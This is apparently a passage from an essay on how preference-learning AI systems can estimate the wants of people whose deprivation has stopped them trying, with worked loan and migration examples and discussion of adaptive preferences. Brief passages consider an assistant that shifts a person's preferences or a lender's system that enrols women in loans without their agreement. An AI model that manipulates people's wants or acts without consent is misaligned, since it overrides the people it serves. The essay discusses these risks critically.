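| Record | What it can settle | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she tried | Whether V is likely to be above c/p | c, p and β |
| What she says | How far to move the estimate, once a₁ and a₀ are known | How often people with and without the want say yes |
| What she does after a constraint is removed | Whether V is likely to be above the new threshold | The constraints that remain, and how often people take up things they don't want |

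The designer can get p by asking people. *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters* (2023) uses the probabilities people report in surveys as a direct measure of their beliefs. This is simplest for a yes-or-no event such as loan approval, where a single number describes the whole belief. For an amount such as future income, survey answers are often too coarse to show how likely people think each value is, so the analyst has to fill in the rest by assuming a shape for the distribution.

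With enough people, the error rates can also be estimated from the data. Three yes-or-no records per person can form eight patterns. The shares of people with each pattern add up to 1, so only seven of the shares are independent. The model also has seven unknowns: the share of people with the want, and two error rates for each record. Two records would give only three independent shares, which is too few to estimate five unknowns.

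*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) builds on a theorem by Kruskal to show when such models have a single solution. Three records are generally enough for two hidden groups if only group membership links the records. Having more independent numbers than unknowns doesn't guarantee a single solution. The paper cites a model with three hidden groups and four yes-or-no records that has 14 unknowns and 15 independent numbers to estimate them from, but infinitely many solutions. A designer who divides people into those with no want, a weak want and a strong want could have this problem.

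Even the simpler model fails where nobody tries. Everyone then has the same attempt record, which leaves only two useful records, too few to estimate all the unknowns. The error rates are therefore hardest to estimate from the data where deprivation has most completely stopped people from trying.

The mathematics also doesn't determine which of the two hidden groups has the want. A solution in which 75 per cent of people have it fits the data exactly as well with the labels swapped, so that 25 per cent have it and hardly ever say so. The designer has to assume that people who want something say yes more often than people who don't, which is plausible but doesn't come from the data.

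### When deprivation affects several records at once

The model multiplies probabilities, which assumes that answers and take-up are related only through the want. In medicine this assumption often fails because severe cases are easier to detect, as Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*. Several tests then tend to find the same patients and miss the same patients. The strength of a want could have a similar effect, since someone with a V of 75 is more likely both to say yes and to apply than someone with a V of 25. Fear could too, if a woman whose family objects to borrowing both denies wanting a loan and turns one down.

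Keddie and colleagues simulated five tests on 500 people, with links between four of the tests, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times for each kind of link. Analyses gave biased estimates of the tests' accuracy if they ignored the links or treated one imperfect test as perfect. A learner makes the second mistake if it treats take-up as the truth and marks interview answers against it.

Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for links even when researchers are unsure that any exist, because doing so reduced precision only slightly. Okkaoglu and colleagues found that specifying which tests were linked substantially improved their estimates. Allowing for links between every possible pair worked reasonably well if the links occurred only among people with the disease or only among people without it, but the model often failed to converge when the links were more complicated. They also warn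 that the usual statistical checks don't reliably show which tests are linked. A designer therefore has to use knowledge of people's lives to work out what might affect two records at once.

Changing the example shows how much this matters. In one version, a quarter of the people with the want are guarded, and they say yes only 10 per cent of the time and apply only 5 per cent of the time. The rest say yes 90 per cent of the time and apply 65 per cent of the time, so the overall rates are still 70 and 50 per cent. In another version, deprivation lowers both rates for everyone with the want, to 30 per cent for saying yes and 20 per cent for applying.

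The remaining change, shown in the table's last column, is to start from 0.40 instead of 0.75. The 0.75 assumes an even spread of wants. Group B's own records can't confirm that, so a designer would have to borrow the assumption from a freer group such as A.

| What the learner knows about someone who never tried | Original model | A quarter guarded | Both rates lower | Start at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
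| Nothing more | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Said yes and applied | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Said yes and didn't apply | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Said no and applied | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Said no and didn't apply | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.12 |

A woman who said yes and applied almost certainly has the want under any of these assumptions, but the estimate for a woman who did neither depends mostly on what the designer assumed.

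Small rates need to be estimated with care. Suppose 15 per cent of people without the want apply, instead of 5 per cent, perhaps because a loan officer pressed them to. After a no, applying would raise the estimate to 0.79 instead of 0.92. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the assumed model of human behaviour can, in contrived cases, make the inferred reward wrong by any amount. They also show that, under reasonable conditions, the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Improving the estimates of a₀ and t₀ is therefore usually worth the effort.

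Disagreement between sources can reveal that one of the equations is wrong. The original model predicts that about 12 in every 100 non-applicants will say no and then apply. If 30 do, chance doesn't explain the difference. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study what to do when two sources conflict because at least one is modeled wrongly. They recommend falling back on a wider range of possible rewards than multiplication would give, though a range that is too wide is of little use. In the loan example, the designer could keep both the interview-based and the take-up-based estimates until someone has asked a few of these people why they changed their minds.

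### Why more of the same records don't help

Suppose a team interviews 1,000 people who never applied for a loan, and 35 per cent say they want one. If people who want a loan say yes 70 per cent of the time, and people who don't say yes 20 per cent of the time, then 30 per cent of the group want a loan. But if people who want one are reluctant to admit it and say yes only 40 per cent of the time, the same result means that 75 per cent want one. Interviewing 100,000 people would measure the 35 per cent more precisely but wouldn't show which of the two estimates is right.

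Alpay and Alpay generalize this point with a short proof in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (October 2026). They consider an AI model that advises a person using an archive of that person's diaries and messages. They imagine two worlds that produce the same records with the same probabilities, although the person would prefer a different action in each. Any method that uses only the records must choose each action with the same probability in both worlds. If it picks the right action for the first world with probability x, it can pick the right action for the second with probability at most 1 − x. One of those probabilities must be a half or less, so the method is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds.

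The proof concerns the worst case. A learner that knows which world is more common can do better on average, but that knowledge comes from its starting figure, and the records add nothing to it. Alpay and Alpay also point out that interventions, justified assumptions, and direct, reliable statements of preference can all separate the two worlds.

Extra records can even make an estimate worse if they are copies. Alpay and Alpay note that repeating a claim in five summaries doesn't create five sources. Suppose a woman tells an interviewer that she doesn't want a loan, the interviewer writes this in a report, and an AI model copies it into her customer profile. If the learner counts all three as separate answers, its estimate falls from 0.75 to 0.14 instead of to 0.53.

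Learning from choices between two options has a similar limit. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the frequency of someone's choices cannot separate how much she values the options, how closely she attends to the difference, and what she picks by default. In its model, the log-odds of choosing option i over option j are

βᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ) + ηᵢⱼ,

where v is value, β is attention and η is the pull of the default. Suppose a shopkeeper chooses a moneylender over a bank 88 per cent of the time, which is log-odds of about 2. She may value the moneylender's loan 2 units more. She may instead value the bank's loan 3 units more and have a habit worth 5 units of going to the moneylender. Or she may pay no attention to the difference and simply have a habit worth 2 units. A larger model or more recorded choices would fit all of these equally well. A prior would favour one of them, but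 no number of further choices could correct it if it was wrong.

### Wants and irrationality

Alpay and Alpay's proof is a restricted version of an older and more troubling result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward plus a "planner", the process that turns what she wants into what she does, including her biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation, every possible reward fits, because each can be paired with a planner that would produce her behaviour. They conclude that whatever a system does on her behalf, some reward would make its regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

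When two explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that a person wants nothing and just behaves the way she does. Another is that she wants exactly what she does at each moment. A third is that she wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action available. A short computer program can produce any of these from a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation has to include much more, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

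Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the last step, that realistic explanations are more complex, but they don't prove it. Preferring simple explanations also fails for a reason that doesn't depend on this conjecture. If we start with a realistic account of a person, reverse everything she wants, and reverse her planner so that it pursues the opposite of the reward it is given, the new account predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple. For example, a discouraged shopkeeper who wants a loan and avoids a pointless application becomes one who hates loans and acts against her own interests.

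Observing her in more environments won't necessarily rule this out, although it can when the learner knows how she turns wants into actions. A learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. People rely on such assumptions whenever they judge that a friend has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann hope a few minimal ones will be enough and that data can supply the rest.

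The loan model already assumes that people with a want say yes more often than people without it. Another assumption would be that a woman who is certain of getting a free loan in private, and understands the terms, will usually take it if she wants it. Designers should write these assumptions down, since an auditor can't find them in the data.

### What interventions add

Interventions help when the competing explanations predict different reactions to them. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study an AI system that observes a user's repeated choices but not their results. Some users misperceive those results. Suppose an option works half the time, but the user notices only 60 per cent of its successes. She will behave exactly like a user who notices every success of an option that works 30 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method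 can use actions alone to distinguish such users better than guessing would. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, several classifiers were right about 50 per cent of the time.

Biechy and colleagues then let the system make an option that the user already believes in fail several times in a row. Unbiased users give it up, while users with confirmation bias discount the bad results and mostly keep choosing it. After 16 rounds of forced failures, the next choices of the two kinds of user overlapped by no more than 10 per cent. A gentler version, which made the option fail only when the user chose it unprompted, took 27 rounds but imposed an average of 9.6 failures on unbiased users, compared with 16.1 for the forced version.

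Forced failures cannot distinguish the user who overlooks successes but always recognises failures from the clear-sighted user, because both react to failures in the same way. Forced successes would work better, since the clear-sighted user would notice all of them and the other user only 60 per cent. Someone who has given up is more like the user who overlooks successes than the one with too much faith in an option, so a guaranteed success is a more informative and kinder test for them than another failure.

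The team that ran the survey where 35 per cent said yes could offer a random sample of non-applicants a loan with guaranteed approval, no forms and no publicity. If 30 per cent of the group want a loan, not many more than 30 per cent should accept. If 75 per cent want one, acceptance could be much higher, unless a hidden constraint remains.

Biechy and colleagues derived all their results on interventions from mathematics and simulated users. They say that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real people, and they recommend consent, low stakes and stopping once the information no longer justifies the burden. They also say that nobody should fabricate outcomes. A bank that wants to test people's beliefs about approval should therefore actually approve the loans.

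### Choosing the next question or trial

Most teams can afford only a few interviews or offers, so they should choose the ones that will reduce their uncertainty most. If q is the probability that someone has the want, the uncertainty in bits is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

It is 1 when q is 0.5 and 0 when the learner is certain. The expected information from a question is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

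For the woman at 0.75, the uncertainty is 0.81 bits. An interview would leave 0.43 bits after a yes and almost 1 bit after a no. A yes has a probability of 0.575, so the average left is 0.67 bits and the interview is worth 0.14 bits. Making her the offer is also worth 0.14 bits, so the team should do whichever is cheaper, usually the interview. After the interview, the offer is worth 0.20 bits if she said no but only 0.06 if she said yes. A team with few offers to make should therefore make most of them to people who said no, and the rest to people who said yes so that it can check how often the two records agree.

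These values depend on the error rates being right. If people with the want don't feel free to answer honestly and say yes only 30 per cent of the time, the same interview yields about 0.007 bits, a twentieth as much, even if the question is well designed.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses expected information to choose questions for a robot that has learned from incomplete teaching. For example, someone showing a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee keeps the cup level but pays little attention to how close it gets to people. A standard learner takes the demonstrations at face value and starts with a false belief about distance, which its early questions then have to correct. The paper's robot instead identifies what the demonstrations taught badly and resets those beliefs to complete uncertainty. It keeps what it learned about the rest and assumes that irrelevant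 objects on the table don't matter. It then asks the person to choose between two movements at a time, and the expected-information rule selects pairs that differ mainly in what was taught badly.

In simulation, this beat the standard method by an average of 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in a task where the teaching had neglected two things. In Merker and colleagues' study with 12 people, the better starting beliefs improved the results, and so did explaining what the robot was unsure about. In some of the simulations, though, the explanations eventually reduced performance, because a person told to attend only to distance gives no information about how to weigh distance against keeping the cup level.

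A preference learner could assume it has been badly taught about things a person never had a realistic chance to get. It would keep what a shopkeeper's purchases show about the stock she likes to sell, but reset its belief about whether she wants a loan. It would then avoid using its first questions to undo the assumption that she doesn't want one. Merker and colleagues' evidence for this is indirect. They assigned participants their goals, so the study tested whether the robot could recover an assigned goal, not a want of the person's own. They also gave the robot the correct list of what it had been taught badly, whereas a preference learner would first have to find where people had stopped trying.

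### Reporting a range

For people who said no and didn't apply, a team could report a range of 0.12 to 0.69, because the figure of 0.37 alone leaves out most of what a reader needs. The team could explain that the low end assumes few people in the group had the want to begin with, and the high end assumes deprivation makes people less likely to say yes or apply. For people who said yes and applied, the range is 0.95 to 0.99. Each range covers only the assumptions the team tried, so the team should list them.

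A close fit to the existing records doesn't justify a narrower range. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a false assumption about rewards can reproduce everything people did and still wrongly predict what they will do after a change. They also cite work showing that some predictions are the same under every reward that fits the data. A team can look for decisions that stay the same in this way. Suppose an invitation to apply costs the bank $1 to send and is worth $5 to someone who wants a loan. Sending it is worthwhile if the chance that the recipient wants one is above 0.20. Every estimate in the table is above that threshold except the lowest one, for people who said no and didn't apply. The bank can therefore invite everyone else without settling which assumptions are right.

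If the decision depends on the assumptions, the team should record the want as unresolved. Alpay and Alpay distinguish an unresolved answer from a recommendation to wait. A system that can't tell whether a woman wants a loan has no grounds for reporting that she would rather put off the decision, or for treating her as content without a loan.

The team also needs to show which groups' estimates depend mainly on the starting figure. One way is to run the model with two different starting figures and compare the results. Changing the starting figure from 0.75 to 0.40 moves the estimate by 0.35 for people the team has neither interviewed nor made an offer to, but by only 0.03 for people who said yes and applied. The team should report this change separately for each village, income level or sex, because an overall result based mostly on well-studied people can hide a group the team knows almost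 nothing about. Groups whose estimates change most should get priority for the next interviews and offers, provided that the people in them can answer freely.

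## When deprivation has changed the want itself

A woman who has lived for years with no prospect of a loan may no longer want one, or may never have thought of wanting one. A preference learner that searches for her hidden want could infer one she doesn't have. *Understanding the Aspiration to Stay* (Schewel, 2015) introduced the term "acquiescent immobility" for people in a similar position, who do not wish to migrate and could not do so anyway. A migration record does not distinguish them from Carling's involuntarily immobile people, who want to leave and can't.

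Schewel used the Senegalese part of the EUMAGINE survey, which covered 2,000 adults aged 18 to 39 in four areas. Of these, 27.7 per cent preferred to stay in Senegal when asked what they would ideally do over the next five years, and 21.5 per cent said they would stay even if given papers for Europe. Almost a third of those who could not afford everything they needed, and so were least likely to have the means to go, preferred to stay.

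The survey also asked people who would turn down the papers for their reasons. Half gave family reasons, and 18 per cent wanted to work in Senegal. Of about 430 people, only eight mentioned a lack of resources and seven said they knew nothing about Europe. Most of these people seem to prefer staying, in which case there is no hidden wish to recover. But short answers can conceal a constraint. A woman who says she doesn't want to travel without her husband may enjoy his company or may need his permission. Another said outright that she was not allowed to travel.

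Schewel (2021) concedes that the category is hard to apply, because nobody can easily tell whether a person could migrate if she has never tried and doesn't want to. Schewel also cites Gallup's finding that 85 per cent of the world's population would not migrate even with the resources and opportunity. A learner that assumes poor people who stay secretly want to leave will usually be wrong.

### Giving up a want and never forming one

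Some people who stay want to leave but expect to fail, so the want is still there to recover.

Others once wanted to leave but gave up. Schewel describes Yasmin Ortiga and Romeo Luis Macabasag's study of Filipino nurses who hoped to work abroad. To stay employable by foreign hospitals, the nurses moved from one clinical job to another within the Philippines. The moves were costly and tiring, and in time many nurses lowered their hopes or resigned themselves to staying. Ayuda en Acción (2025), a study of immobility in five countries, likewise reports that trauma and failed migration change what people aspire to. These earlier wants often leave traces, such as a nursing degree or an old visa application, which show that a person once wanted to go but not whether she still does.

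Still others never formed the wish. In rural Mexico, Diana Mata-Codesal found people with no clear desire to migrate or to stay. Tishenina argues in *Aspirations, Immobility, and the Future of Migration Studies* that researchers rarely study people who never consider moving, and that these people have other attachments and plans instead. A learner should therefore not treat the absence of the wish as a gap to fill.

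| Condition | Example | What there is to recover | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants it but doesn't try | Someone who longs to leave but expects a visa refusal | A present want | Private answers, and what she does once her chances improve |
| Gave it up | A nurse who no longer applies to foreign hospitals | A past want and the reason it ended | Old attempts and plans, and her own account of them |
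| Never formed it | A villager who has never considered leaving | Only the purposes that leaving might serve | What she values in general, and her reaction after seeing the option |
| Considered it and prefers not to | A father who would refuse papers to stay with his children | A want to stay | His reasons, and the choices of similar people who could go |

A learner can at best predict how the villager in the third row would react to the idea of leaving. If it reports that prediction as an existing want, it attributes to her a wish she has never had.

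### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster gave the best-known account of how people give up wants, using the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. If all that matters is satisfying wants, keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm, because he doesn't want them. Elster replied that the fox stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference cannot justify keeping them from him. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey summarises Elster's charge: such preferences are not autonomous. The fox doesn't notice that his preference has changed. The charge doesn't apply to someone who deliberately trains herself to want less, as the Stoics advised, because she has chosen her preference.

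The Filipino nurses could fit either description. One nurse may choose to stop planning her life around leaving. Another, more like the fox, may gradually come to believe that foreign hospitals are dreadful places to work, without having learned anything new about them. A learner could ask both whether a colleague with a firm job offer abroad should accept it. If the second nurse says yes, her own indifference may have more to do with not having an offer than with the hospitals.

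In the Senegalese data, Schewel found no significant relationship between how people described their household finances and whether they preferred to stay, after adjusting for family, education and other differences. If constraints make people content, those with the fewest options should be the most willing to stay, so this result counts against the idea that poverty had led large numbers of people to stop wanting to leave. The test is imperfect, because immigration rules also stop many people who could afford the journey.

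Ignorance of the alternatives doesn't explain the pattern well either. The share who preferred to stay was 31 per cent among people with no formal schooling, 14 per cent among those with only primary schooling, 24 per cent among those with secondary and 28 per cent among those with higher education. If people were content because they knew too little about the world, the share should have kept falling as schooling increased.

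Schewel also considers whether people who can't leave merely rationalise staying. Schewel replies that migrants rationalise their decisions too, and that rationalisation doesn't explain why one person wants to leave when another under similar constraints doesn't. The second reply is better, but it shows only that the constraint is not the whole cause. Some of the nurses kept hoping for years, but others may still have stopped because of the lack of foreign jobs.

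### Wellbeing is a separate question

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting hardship often learn to be satisfied with little, so their contentment is poor evidence that their lives are going well. The LibreTexts textbook section *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this as a common reason for rejecting happiness as an account of wellbeing.

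A woman in Darou Mousty, one of the rural areas in the Senegalese study, told an interviewer that women there have few rights and that the father leads the family. When asked whether this was a problem, she said she didn't think so. On Sen's view, her answer doesn't show that the arrangement is good for her. It also doesn't show that she secretly wants a different one. A learner should therefore estimate what she would choose separately from what would improve her life. If it merges the two into one score called "preference", readers won't know which of them the score measures.

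Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, addresses the same problem with a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, such as living in good health, moving about freely and taking part in politics. She argues that a government owes people these opportunities whether or not they ask for them, though each person may decide not to use them. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry part of southern India who had no reliable supply of clean water and apparently felt no anger about it. After a government programme encouraged them to examine their situation, they began to demand clean water from local officials. The list would have given the government a reason to supply the water before anyone complained.

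The list implies that the woman in Darou Mousty should be free to leave, but not that she should want to. It can give a designer a reason to offer her an opportunity. But if the designer used it as data about her wants, the system would show that everybody wants everything on the list.

Lists can also leave things out. Schewel (2026), in *The Capability to Stay*, cites consultations in El Salvador which found that violence and a lack of leisure time were central to the experience of poverty, though standard global indices included neither. Schewel therefore suggests asking residents what they would need to live well where they are.

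### Partial adaptation and the charge of disrespect

The philosopher Serene Khader argues that many apparently adaptive preferences are partial or strategic. A woman may accept her husband's authority over travel but resist it over their daughters' schooling. She may also go along with him because she could lose her home if she defied him. In that case deprivation has made her want very risky to act on but hasn't changed it, so she belongs in the first row of the table. Khader concludes that outsiders should consult people before trying to change such preferences, since a woman who complies with a rule usually knows better than an outsider what she gains by it.

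Critics object that calling a preference adaptive disrespects the person who holds it. The philosopher Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum's account includes one kind of respect for people but not another, and that an acceptable account must include both. The two kinds are roughly respect for a woman's capacity to form values and respect for the values she has formed.

Schewel similarly criticizes some researchers for explaining staying by a weak "capacity to aspire", which assumes that anyone with ambition would want to migrate. One university student in Dakar was ambitious but wanted to succeed in Senegal and help their parents there, as an uncle had done. However, most of the people Schewel quotes had at least secondary education, so we can learn little from their interviews about how people without schooling form their aspirations.

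Defenders of the term can reply that it describes how a preference arose and implies nothing about the person's intelligence, and that rich people adapt to their circumstances too. They can add that if researchers never question preferences formed under deprivation, whoever imposed the deprivation gets to decide what its victims want. These replies justify asking the woman in Darou Mousty about her life, but not ignoring her answer.

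A designer who ignores it also can no longer discover a mistake. Suppose a system counts "yes" as evidence that a woman wants a loan, and "no" as evidence that deprivation has distorted her preferences. Then no answer she gives can lower its estimate that she wants one. In the model from the previous section, 30 per cent of people who want a loan say no, compared with 80 per cent of those who don't. A designer who suspects that fear or resignation affects the answers should say how far it raises the 30 per cent figure. If it reaches 80 per cent, a "no" isn't evidence either way. A "no" is evidence that she wants a loan only if people who want one answer "no" more often than people who don't, and a designer would need good evidence to claim that.

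### What an uncertain estimate permits

Suppose a loan is worth $100 to a woman who wants it and costs a woman who doesn't $200 in fees and worry. A bank could enrol every woman automatically. It could ask each woman first, at a cost of $2, and enrol those who say yes. Or it could spend $5 to make each woman an approved offer that she can accept in a minute or ignore. As before, 70 per cent of women who want a loan say yes when asked, and so do 20 per cent of those who don't. Assume that 90 per cent of women who want a loan accept the easy offer, and so do 5 per cent of those who don't.

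| What the bank does | Average gain if 75 per cent want a loan | Average gain if 40 per cent want one |
|---|---|---|
| Enrols her | $25 | −$80 |
| Asks, then enrols her if she says yes | $40.50 | $2 |
| Makes the loan easy to accept | $60 | $25 |

The easy offer works best because each woman makes the final decision and usually knows more about her wants than the bank does. It also does the least damage if the bank has overestimated demand.

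The comparison changes if deprivation makes women reluctant to accept. If 75 per cent of women want a loan but only 20 per cent of those take up the offer, its value falls to $7.50 per woman, while automatic enrolment is still worth $25. A bank that trusted its 75 per cent figure would therefore choose enrolment and put women into debt after they had ignored its offer. But the bank can't confirm that figure from the women's own records, and if only 40 per cent want a loan, enrolment loses $80 per woman while the offer loses only $3. These sums also leave out the wrong of lending to someone without her agreement.

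A rule to act only on expressed preferences (what people have said or chosen) would forbid automatic enrolment. The rule gives each person a veto, lets outsiders check what the system did, and stops a lender from presenting its sales targets as its customers' hidden wants. It also protects people who have accepted a disappointment. A nurse who has stopped hoping to work abroad could be worse off if an assistant revives the wish but the nurse still can't get a visa.

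The usual objection to relying on expressed preferences is that injustice may have shaped them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel argues that preferences are an unreliable guide to what people really want or deserve because they adapt to people's circumstances, and that AI systems that act on them could perpetuate entrenched discrimination. This is a good reason to distrust a record of someone's choices, but it doesn't make a designer's guess more reliable. A woman who has never tried to borrow, and whom nobody has asked about it, has expressed no preference for a system to follow. Expressed preferences are best defended as a limit on what a system does to her. An inferred want can still justify asking her a question or making an option available to her.

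In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preferences as the target for general-purpose AI assistants. They consider serving the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. This helps when someone holds a false belief, such as a shopkeeper who wrongly expects a refusal. But when someone's preferences have adapted to oppression, better information doesn't help an assistant choose between her old and new preferences, because the new ones are no more informed or rational than the old. An assistant that serves her current preferences also risks shifting them in undesirable ways.

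Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose holding an assistant to the standards of a good human one. It would admit uncertainty about what a person wants and avoid assuming that her preferences in one context apply in another. When a choice is hard, it would help her make an informed decision without claiming to know the best answer. It would let her values change without manipulating them. An assistant helping a young woman in Dakar plan her career might therefore mention scholarships abroad alongside local courses, but it would not push the scholarships on a guess that she was suppressing a wish to leave. They leave it to society to settle the details, which would include how often an assistant may return to a subject after someone has said no.

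### When exposure creates the want

Giving people an option to find out whether they already wanted it can create the want. In Morocco's Todgha Valley, incomes and living conditions improved for decades, yet people kept leaving for the cities and Europe. De Haas writes in *A theory of migration* (2021), in a passage quoted by Schewel, that aspirations rose faster than living standards. Education, the media and the visible wealth of returning migrants changed young people's idea of a good life, and many became "virtually obsessed with leaving". An auditor who used these young people's behaviour to estimate how many of their grandparents had secretly wanted to leave would have got much too high a figure.

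The experiments described earlier can help tell a new want from an old one, but they can't show whether creating the new want was wrong. A want that someone forms after learning what is possible is as much their own as any other. The Ethiopian parents who watched documentaries about successful farmers later spent more on their children's schooling, and few people would call that a distortion. A want formed under pressure is more worrying. Tishenina describes "acquiescent mobility", in which people move because those around them treat staying as failure.

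People may also take a new option because they have lost an old one. Schewel retells David Bacon's account of Veracruz, Mexico, after the North American Free Trade Agreement. Between 1995 and 2010, the price Mexican producers received for pork fell by 56 per cent and 4,000 pig farms closed. A subsidiary of the American company Smithfield Foods had opened a huge pig farm in the area. People left, and Smithfield recruited many of them to work at a slaughterhouse in North Carolina. A learner that saw only the recruitment and the departures would conclude that the company had removed an obstacle to a long-standing wish. Anyone who tests what people want by giving them more options should therefore check that their existing option has not got worse.

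Even asking a question can change what someone wants. Tishenina warns that surveys may prompt people to repeat common sentiments about mobility that they never held. Decision researchers have found that people often form a preference on the spot. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude that asking about preferences is itself an intervention. They propose treating a person's preferences as something an AI system inevitably changes, and limiting how it may change them.

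One of their limits compares the person's expected preferences at time t under the system with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. If d measures the distance between the two, the gap is

Δₜ = d(E[θₜ with the system], E[θₜ under the baseline]),

where θₜ stands for her preferences and E for the expected value. The sum of the gaps must stay within a budget B, and no single gap may exceed a maximum δ.

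Suppose a woman's interest in borrowing, on a scale from 0 to 100, would stay at 10 for four weeks if an assistant left the subject alone. With the assistant, her interest over those weeks is 10, 14, 20 and 26. The differences are 0, 4, 10 and 16, which add up to 30, so a budget of 20 would forbid the assistant's behaviour. This makes sense if a lender built the assistant to sell loans. But if her interest is 10 because no bank in her district has ever lent to women, the same rule preserves the effects of discrimination. It could also have blocked the programme that led the Indian women to demand clean water.

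Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect structural harm, and say that preserving a person's agency may then require intervention. They allow other baselines, such as comparing educational software with a human tutor. For the loan, a designer could use the change in similar women's interest after a bank opened nearby. If their interest rose from 10 to 15, 20 and then 25, the gaps add up to only 2 and the rule permits the assistant. The designer should have to defend the choice of baseline openly, because it decides the result in this case.

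Another of their limits is that the person should endorse how things went, judged by her preferences at the end. This would rule out an assistant whose users regret following it. It can't settle the loan case, because a woman may be glad she borrowed if she came to want a loan, but may also be glad she stayed out of debt if she was left alone.

Kanwal and Tran's advice for uncertain cases is more useful here. The less confident a system is about what someone wants, the more it should favour actions that preserve or expand that person's future options. For a woman who may or may not want a loan, that could mean an offer with no deadline, a period in which she can return the money without a fee, and no reminders unless she asks for them.
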